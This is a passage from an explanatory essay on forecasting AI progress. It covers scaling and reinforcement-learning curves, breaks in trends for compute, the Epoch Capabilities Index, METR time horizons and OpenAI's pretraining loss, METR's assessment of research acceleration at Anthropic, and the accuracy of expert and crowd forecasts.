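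They then checked whether lines fitted to one group of models held for models released over the next few months. On four of six tasks, the share of new models below the line stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, the line kept rising as developers got better results from the same compute. The test covered only levels of compute that earlier models had already reached, so it shows that some limits were stable over time, but not that the lines extend to larger models. It also was not a controlled experiment, since the most popular base models may have received the most careful later training.

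### Emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to "emergent abilities", where small models perform at about chance on a task and larger ones suddenly do well. If these jumps are real, researchers could not predict them from experiments on small models.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that apparent jumps can come from all-or-nothing scoring. On a ten-step problem where one mistake makes the answer wrong, a model that gets each step right 50% of the time solves the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. Its success rate rises to 11% when it gets each step right 80% of the time, 35% at 90%, and 60% at 95%. Scores based only on final answers therefore stay near zero and then rise rapidly, even though giving credit for each step would show steady progress.

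Changing the score does not remove every jump. Lourie and colleagues mention later work in which some abilities remained "stubbornly emergent". Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that some abilities appear only once a model's loss falls below a threshold, which suggests a real change in what the model can do. And when a user needs the whole answer to be right, as with a program that does not run if one line is wrong, a jump in the all-or-nothing score is also a jump in usefulness.

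For a forecaster, the main question in this dispute is whether anyone can find a smoothly improving measure before the jump. One candidate is the success rate over many attempts. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem will usually fail a single test, but has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. In the Pythia back-test, Schaeffer and colleagues could use thousands of attempts to measure abilities that rarely showed up in a single try. This works only if a computer can check the answers quickly and someone thinks to test the ability.

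### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, and training makes the behaviour that earned a reward more likely. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so researchers usually fit an S-shaped curve with a ceiling. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the rise is.

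Researchers fitted a curve to the scores of a model with 8 billion parameters over its first 50,000 GPU-hours of training (a GPU-hour is one hour on one AI chip). The curve closely predicted the model's scores up to 100,000 GPU-hours. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours matched the scores up to 45,000.

These extrapolations are much shorter than those for pretraining loss, and a flattening curve makes them easier. Suppose a model starts at 30% and has a ceiling of 60%, with C_mid at 10,000 GPU-hours and B equal to 1. It will score 55% after 50,000 hours and 57% after 100,000. A forecaster who predicted no improvement from there, at 50,000 hours, would be wrong by only two points.

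The curves are perhaps more useful for choosing between methods. Khatri and colleagues found that methods had different ceilings, and that some with better early scores fell behind later. Doing one part of the calculation at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. A developer who compared only early scores could choose the wrong method, but might notice the mistake by fitting curves.

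Predictability also depends on the subject. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that forecasts of performance at up to twice the compute were reliable in mathematics but less so in coding and planning. In the same study, two models, Qwen and Gemma, received the same mathematics training. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. A smooth curve for the trained skill is therefore of little use in predicting side effects on other skills.

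Longer forecasts have worked in games. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate predictions across a hundredfold increase in compute in two games, Starpilot and Craftax. Elo ratings, the kind used for chess players, were much more predictable than average game scores. It is unclear whether these results would carry over to language models, which already have skills from pretraining when reinforcement learning begins and are then trained on many kinds of problem.

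### Scale-dependent algorithms

Developers use small experiments to choose methods as well as to forecast results. Small experiments work best when a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every size. A scale-dependent algorithm saves more in larger runs, and in small ones it may have no benefit or make the model worse.

Suppose the reducible loss is C^(−0.05) with an old method and 1.1 × C^(−0.06) with a new one, where C is compute. The new method's loss is 10% higher at one unit of compute, and the two are equal at about 14,000 units. At a million units, the old method needs 2.4 times as much compute to match the new method's loss, and at a hundred million it needs 5.9 times as much. A laboratory that tested both methods only below 14,000 units would reject the one that is better at large scale, unless it measured the exponents accurately enough to see that the curves would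 cross. The exponents differ so little that poor tuning could easily hide the difference.

The Transformer already outperformed the LSTM, an older type of language model, in small runs, but its advantage seems to grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the two using models with up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to about 10^22 operations, the largest scale in the study, they estimated that the change from LSTMs to early Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. Researchers relying on small experiments would have chosen the right design but greatly underestimated how much compute it would save at larger scales.

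Most of the other improvements tested saved about the same proportion of compute at every size, usually less than half. Small experiments can measure these savings well if researchers test the improvements together. Multiplying the savings measured separately gives a 21.7-fold reduction in compute, but the combined reduction was only 7.9-fold.

Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that algorithmic efficiency had improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for about 3,400-fold at 2023 levels of compute, and less than a hundredfold in small runs. They attribute most of the gain to two scale-dependent changes, the Transformer and Hoffmann's correction. But they also extrapolate from very small models, and their results may not hold at larger scales. They acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM could narrow its gap with the Transformer.

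If they are right, the measured rate of progress depends on which method is the baseline. For example, one can train ever larger Transformers each year with a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each token. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at about twice that of ordinary Transformers, because the design is the same every year and only the compute grows. Ho and colleagues assume in their main estimate from benchmark scores that a new algorithm helps equally at every scale, but they note that the true gain may grow with compute.

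Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects the distortion to be small in AI companies' own estimates. Companies probably compare new methods with ones from a few months earlier, and compute grows much less in that time than it did between the LSTM and today's models. But Davidson's numbers are invented for illustration, and he asks companies to publish data on how this year's methods perform with last year's compute, which would settle the matter.

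Gundlach and colleagues infer that a limit on compute would slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use, because researchers would not see the benefits of some methods in small runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for the pattern. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were looking for them as their training runs grew. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that work better at a fixed size, and past experiments cannot show how many they would find.

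## Trends across released AI models, and where they broke

A plot of released models against their release dates lacks the control of a scaling experiment, but it reflects everything companies changed, including improvements that no small experiment had tested. Four such series are long enough to extrapolate: training compute, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizon, and the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models. All four have changed slope at different times.

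### Training compute

In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, estimated the compute used to train well-known AI models since 2012. They counted the operations training required when a paper gave enough detail, and otherwise multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. Their *AI and Compute* found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold in about five years, doubling every 3.4 months. They listed reasons the growth might continue, such as more chips working in parallel, but noted that cost would eventually limit it.

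A doubling every 3.4 months is more than elevenfold growth a year, far faster than chips get cheaper. If the largest training run cost $10 million in 2018 and the price of an operation halved every two years, five more years of the trend would have raised the cost of a single run to over $350 billion.

The trend ended with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from October 2017. Extending it to May 2020 implied a training run with more than 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced that month, used about twice as much. Epoch AI later looked at more models over a longer period and estimated that training compute had grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010, doubling every five or six months. Over five years, forecasts based on the two rates differ by a factor of about a hundred.

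Compute is also only one source of improvement in models. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to find better algorithms.

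Ho and colleagues estimated algorithmic efficiency by combining the trend in ECI with data on each model's compute. They found that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If compute also grows 4.5-fold a year, the combined effect would equal a 27-fold yearly increase in compute with fixed methods. Algorithms would account for slightly more than half of that growth, measured in doublings.

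Such estimates depend on which models are included. If one company uses a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, the next company to reach the same level will appear to have made a huge leap in efficiency. The estimates also depend on outsiders' guesses about compute, and Kaplan says public guesses for Claude models have typically been too high. If the overestimates are largest for recent models, compute has grown more slowly than outsiders think and algorithms have improved faster.

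### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI tracks the frontier of the ECI, the highest score any model has reached by a given date. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has since risen in a straight line by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

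The smallest of those first models, o1-mini, scored about 137. Adding 6 points a year to that score would have put the best model of November 2025 at about 144, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154. Each doubling of the time horizon adds about 5 points, so a forecast that was 10 points too low would have underestimated the time horizon about fourfold.

The date of the break is less certain than its size. A separate analysis by Epoch AI finds that progress sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. Either the date is imprecise, which is likely with so few frontier models, or something else started the acceleration. Over those months, companies trained models with more reinforcement learning, let them use more compute to answer each question, and taught them to reason at length. The trend line alone doesn't show how much each change contributed.

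Epoch AI also looked for the break in four measures of capability. The one based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Reinforcement learning has concentrated on other settings, which may explain the lack of acceleration. If so, part of the break in the ECI reflects a closer match between what companies train for and what most benchmarks test.

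Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40% in October 2024, according to Epoch AI. That supports a real break, but less than it would if the two measures were independent. Both rely mostly on problems whose answers a computer can check, the kind that suit reinforcement learning best.

### The time horizon

METR measures time horizons with tasks such as speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips, which takes a programmer about eight hours, according to Understanding AI. GPT-2, from 2019, could manage only tasks that take people about two seconds. GPT-5, from 2025, could manage tasks that take people about three hours, 5,400 times as long. That is a little over 12 doublings in six and a half years, or about one every six months.

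In March 2025, METR estimated that the length of tasks AI models could complete was doubling every seven months. It suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024, but only a handful of models supported this. In January, METR (2026) replaced the test with a larger set of tasks and remeasured 14 of its 33 models. Most of the new results fell within the old margins of error, but the trend since 2024 now pointed to a doubling about every 3.6 months. That is roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original rate.

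Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was the most capable model METR had measured by then, with a 50% horizon of about 5 hours 20 minutes. The table extends each rate from that point.

| Date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| May 2026 | 10 hours | 17 hours |
| November 2026 | 17 hours | 54 hours |
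| November 2027 | 57 hours | 540 hours |

At 40 hours a week, 57 hours is about a week and a half of human work and 540 hours is more than three months.

The next measurement could not show which rate was right. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By then, the old rate implied a horizon of about 7 hours and the new one about 9. METR estimated 12 hours, but as Cotra points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes both forecasts. The model had solved nearly every task in the test, so METR could not tell exactly how good it was. The test also had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long those would take people instead of measuring it.

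A statistical re-analysis suggests that the growth rate is more trustworthy than any single horizon. METR treats the average time of the people who completed a task as its exact difficulty. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous analyst, allowed for several kinds of error in those times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons moved much more:

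- Counting people who tried a task and failed raised them by 28% to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

This is expected on a logarithmic chart. If METR's testers were all twice as fast as ordinary programmers, every horizon would be half as long as it should be, and the line would shift down without changing slope. An error that grew with task length would change the slope. For example, METR may have given the hardest tasks to its best programmers, in which case the long tasks are harder than their recorded times suggest and horizons have been growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

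METR has since added longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on skills needed for AI research, including some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse when success was hard to define. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential trend therefore describes tasks with clear answers, and other tasks have no comparable long record.

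### Pretraining loss

OpenAI kept its loss figures private until November 2026, when Pachocki published them for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the series. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

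The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and that models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. GPT-4o, from 2024, was at about 0.90. A model typically gives the right token a probability of 41% at a loss of 0.90 and 47% at 0.76. Going from 0.90 to 0.76 would have taken more than six years at the old rate, but takes less than one at the new rate. A straight line drawn through these figures at the end of 2025 would have been badly wrong within months.

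OpenAI's models improved greatly during the years when their loss hardly moved. Kaplan compares the loss of several with their scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, known as the AECI. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores below both reasoning models. The mismatch between loss and score is smaller among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Reinforcement learning explains the gaps in score in both families, so a forecast based on loss alone would have missed most of the progress of 2024 and 2025.

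The reverse happened in 2026, when loss fell sharply but the ECI kept to its existing trend. METR's own index, the MCI, also stayed on trend. In a research note of December 2026, which Techkoll describes, Megan Kinniment and two colleagues at METR suggest that a model's score depends on the strength of its pretraining and on how well it uses the tokens it writes while working on a problem. The balance between the two has differed among OpenAI's models. If reasoning improved first and pretraining later, the index could rise steadily throughout. They present this as a hypothesis. If it is right, the straight line in the ECI is partly a result of good timing, because one source of progress picked up as another slowed, much as Kurzweil's overlapping S-curves require.

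There are also ordinary explanations for the break in OpenAI's loss. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that delayed gains arrived all at once. It was widely known in the industry that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the February break. OpenAI could then apply two years of improvements and use the extra chips it had acquired in the meantime, which would account for several large gains in quick succession.

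Loss fell from 0.99 to about 0.76 in the four years from GPT-3.5 to November 2026, an average of nearly 0.06 a year. If OpenAI was catching up, 0.06 is a better guide to the long-run pace than 0.156, and the fall should slow once the backlog is gone. If AI is speeding up the research, the fall should continue or get faster. Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

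Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, gives some support to gw. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat, so OpenAI had more catching up to do. A general acceleration in AI research should have affected both companies, and perhaps it did, but much of the sevenfold figure seems to be due to OpenAI's slow progress before 2026. Even a comparison of slopes is rough, because each company tests on its own code.

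The break could also be partly an artefact of measurement. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that such an artefact explains the shape of the curve, and OpenAI admits that it has only a small amount of text for the test. Mowshowitz doubts this explanation but points to a possible problem with the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a passage into 100 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, and the new one splits it into 90 longer tokens. A model that predicts the passage exactly as well will now have a loss of 1.11 per token. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the change would have hidden some of the progress made up to 2024, making the early years look too flat, but it could not by itself produce a steep fall two years later.

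### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Public data series can show that progress has sped up but not why. From August to October 2026, METR looked for the cause at Anthropic. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work and notes that METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models.

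METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is the AECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give multiples from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowers the estimate to 1.4.

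The estimate of 1.9 includes models that Anthropic used internally and had not released. An earlier estimate was about 1.7, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The public models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Anthropic's large Mythos model and no other change in pace, but the internal models scored too high for that. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump combined with a smaller change of slope, to 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits quite well. On METR's trend, the AECI rises by 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before the break. With dprkay's multiplier, it would rise by about 25. The two forecasts for the following year are close, but they imply different amounts of lasting acceleration.

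METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, but called that figure substantially uncertain. If progress is twice as fast as before, the estimate implies that it would be roughly 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up, but thought that factors other than AI had played a larger part in late 2025.

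Anthropic reported that contributors add eight times as much code a day to the company's shared software as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa argues in one of METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. But research also needs ideas and experiments, and experiments take compute, so a team that writes code eight times as fast may spend longer waiting for chips.

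Readers cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to METR, Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed this evidence, saying it could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to publish a table of the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. It adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to weigh it. The redactions therefore hide an important part of the argument, but probably not decisive proof.

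The estimate has practical consequences, because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out its two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much.
2. AI's work on research is a plausible cause, as opposed to more compute or other inputs.

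On Cotra's reading, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed a separate early-warning threshold.

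### One speed-up at two companies

nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, that METR may have attributed to AI assistance an acceleration that had an older cause. The frontier of the ECI became about twice as steep in 2024, but only because OpenAI's trend did. Anthropic's trend did not change that year but became about twice as steep in late 2025, which is visible in the public ECI without any internal models. Each company sped up once. If the whole industry had sped up twice, the frontier would be four times as steep as it was before 2024, and it is not.

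OpenAI's acceleration coincided with large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Nobody credited the acceleration to coding agents, which were not yet good enough to help much. If Anthropic scaled up the same kind of training a year later, the slope of its trend might have doubled for the same reason. A forecaster would then expect Anthropic's progress to continue at the new rate, with no further acceleration from AI doing research.

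This fits the lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers together. METR says that figure could also be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The argument also fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It fits less easily with the claim that AI accounted for most of the speed-up by October 2026, but that claim rests largely on evidence outsiders can't see. Scores over the next year or two should help distinguish the two explanations, because training for reasoning can explain one lasting change of slope, whereas AI that keeps improving the research should steepen the curve again.

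An industry total can accelerate when no company does, because the faster-growing companies become a larger share of it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds this pattern in the combined revenue of leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Throughout that time, OpenAI grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts at 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. Someone who extrapolated the total without knowing this would mistake the changing mix of companies for a general speed-up.

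### Benchmarks against work inside companies

All of these trends describe performance on tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives data on real work. It estimated that in October OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

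Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these data, and similar figures from Google's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model, with extrapolations of METR's chart. Naam converts a model's ECI score into a METR time horizon, then compares it with the length of the real tasks at which the same company's agents succeed 80% of the time. For the models the companies used, the benchmark-derived horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

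The conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict, so the gap was widening.

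One of the three objections from Naam's critics is that the ECI may be the wrong starting point. Naam converted ECI scores into horizons rather than measuring the horizons directly, and the relation between the two scales may have changed since Epoch AI launched the index. But a ratio of 33 is about five doublings. At 5 ECI points per doubling, the scores would have to be 25 points too high to explain it, so the relation itself would have to have broken down.

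Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could explain part of the ratio of 133, which compares OpenAI's agents with the best model from any company. It does not explain the ratio of 33, which compares the same models on both measures. Anthropic has not published comparable data on its own work.

The most damaging objection is that some of the tasks people give agents are impossible, perhaps because the instructions are unclear or the agent lacks the access it needs. METR removes such tasks from its tests. If 15% of real tasks are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon becomes very short. If more than 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon, however capable it is. Impossible tasks affect the 50% horizon much less, and OpenAI's figure of 46% suggests that its agents' 50% horizon is not far below two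 to four hours, which is much longer than 12 minutes but still short of the benchmark extrapolations.

On the other hand, a company that wants to automate research also has to deal with unclear instructions, so removing them makes a benchmark less like real work. METR found a similar gap between benchmarks and real work in an experiment, published in its *Notes*, with SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI agents can fix faults in real software. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests.

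The evidence that AI is improving slowly at real-world work is weaker than the evidence that benchmarks overstate how well it does that work. OpenAI's success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. An 80% success rate on 12-minute tasks and a 46% rate on tasks of about three hours imply that each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. At that rate, October's agents succeeded as often as March's agents did on tasks about one-sixth as long. Task length therefore doubled roughly every two or three months, even faster than METR's recent trend. The calculation assumes that researchers gave the agents the same kinds of work throughout, which is doubtful, since people who learn what an agent does well tend to give it more of that work.

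## How people's forecasts of AI have scored

People forecasting AI can use information that isn't in a trend line, such as news of a promising method or doubts about funding. Comparing the accuracy of their forecasts with that of extending the trend known at the time shows whether this information helps. In recent years, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise, and extending the trend has often been at least as accurate. Forecasts of AI's effects on politics and the economy have erred in both directions.

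### Kurzweil's dated predictions

In 1999 Kurzweil published predictions for 2009 and 2019 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyses the book as one of five cases. Stuart Armstrong also recruited volunteers to score the predictions, and they judged about half of those for 2009 to be right. For 2019, 34 volunteers marked up to 105 statements each. About half of their verdicts were "false", another 15% were "weakly false", and a quarter were "true" or "weakly true".

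The volunteers unanimously judged five predictions for 2019 false, all about virtual reality. One was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eye. The best-scoring prediction, which required no new technology, was that a human underclass would still exist.

These scores depend on how a reviewer divides the text into predictions. *Assessing Kurzweil* points out that Kurzweil and Armstrong divided it differently. Kurzweil wrote, for example, that computers would be embedded in walls, furniture, clothing, jewellery and bodies. A reviewer can count that as one failed prediction or as five, some of them partly true.

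According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil began studying rates of technological change because many companies build what they intended and still fail through bad timing. Some readers have suggested that most of his predictions for 2009 had come true by 2019, but a prediction that comes true ten years late is a failure by that standard.

### Surveys of AI researchers

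Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 researchers in late 2023 when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. In earlier surveys with the same question, that date was 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022. It therefore moved 13 years earlier between the last two surveys, a period in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released.

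The date also depends on the wording. Researchers asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50% gave an average of 17 years away. Others were asked for the chance in fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. When the question was about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the combined forecast was 2116, although occupations consist of tasks. To combine the answers, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three estimates and averaged the curves. Both steps involve judgement, as Adamczewski explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). Many respondents probably had no firm date in mind, and the question partly shaped the one they gave.

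Narrower questions are easier to score. In the 2023 survey, the researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers, the median forecast was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI solved one such problem in September 2026, and mathematicians working with AI had a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. The 2024 median was about 28 years too late. Extrapolating from past results would not have helped, because AI had never solved such a problem before.

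A spreadsheet error led a 2012 paper by Armstrong and Sotala to report that predictions by AI experts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) identified the mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Later contests, which compared forecasts with outcomes, give better evidence on what experts know.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had created the mathematics benchmark MATH, paid for forecasts of what the best scores on four benchmarks would be in June of each of the next four years. The forecasters submitted their predictions on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities.

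In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first forecasts with the results. The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%. The forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, and the outcome was 50.3%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, the forecast was 57% and the outcome was about 68%. A video benchmark also improved slightly faster than forecast. Progress was somewhat slower than forecast on the fourth benchmark, which tests whether models can recognise images altered to fool them.

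The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google model published on the date the forecasts were for. Had Google published it a day later, the best score would still have been about 7% and the same forecast would have been too high. But the forecast for 2025, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high, was only a little over 50%, and AI reached that level three years early.

MATH was too new to have a trend, but forecasters could have used other benchmarks to judge how quickly scores might rise. A reader of Steinhardt's review mentioned LAMBADA, where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. Nagy and colleagues similarly drew on the records of other technologies.

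Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023 and published his reasoning. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result, 69.6%, was slightly below his median and the MMLU result slightly above. The crowd at Metaculus, a forecasting website, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Their median at one point was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had estimated that combining two published methods would already give 74.2%. Steinhardt's reasoning was mostly sound, but he had forgotten that larger models usually train on more text. Two questions are too few to establish anyone's skill, but they show the value of listing the improvements that are already achievable.

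### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the institute describes in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease. Others were superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record on earlier questions, mostly about world events. Participants earned rewards for accurate forecasts and for persuasive arguments.

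By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table uses data from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* to show the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
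| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

General progress in language models contributed to all four surprises, so they are not independent. Still, Steinhardt's review shows that some of the ranges were very narrow. In the tournament's first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. The best score had passed 55% by June 2023.

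Experts also expected more progress than superforecasters in climate technology, but there their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. The experts' better results on AI may therefore be partly due to a general optimism about technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

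Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. Weak evidence suggested that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The choice of questions partly explains these results, since many concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have been very inaccurate for AI benchmarks.

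Metaculus analyzed every AI-related forecast on its own platform and found that the crowd's forecasts clearly outperformed naive baselines, though these are easier to beat than a well-chosen trend line.

### The LEAP panel and the 2025 survey

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. In its fourth round, in late 2025, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The test set was small, though. According to a reader's comment, 33% meant five problems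 out of 15, and earlier models had solved three between them.

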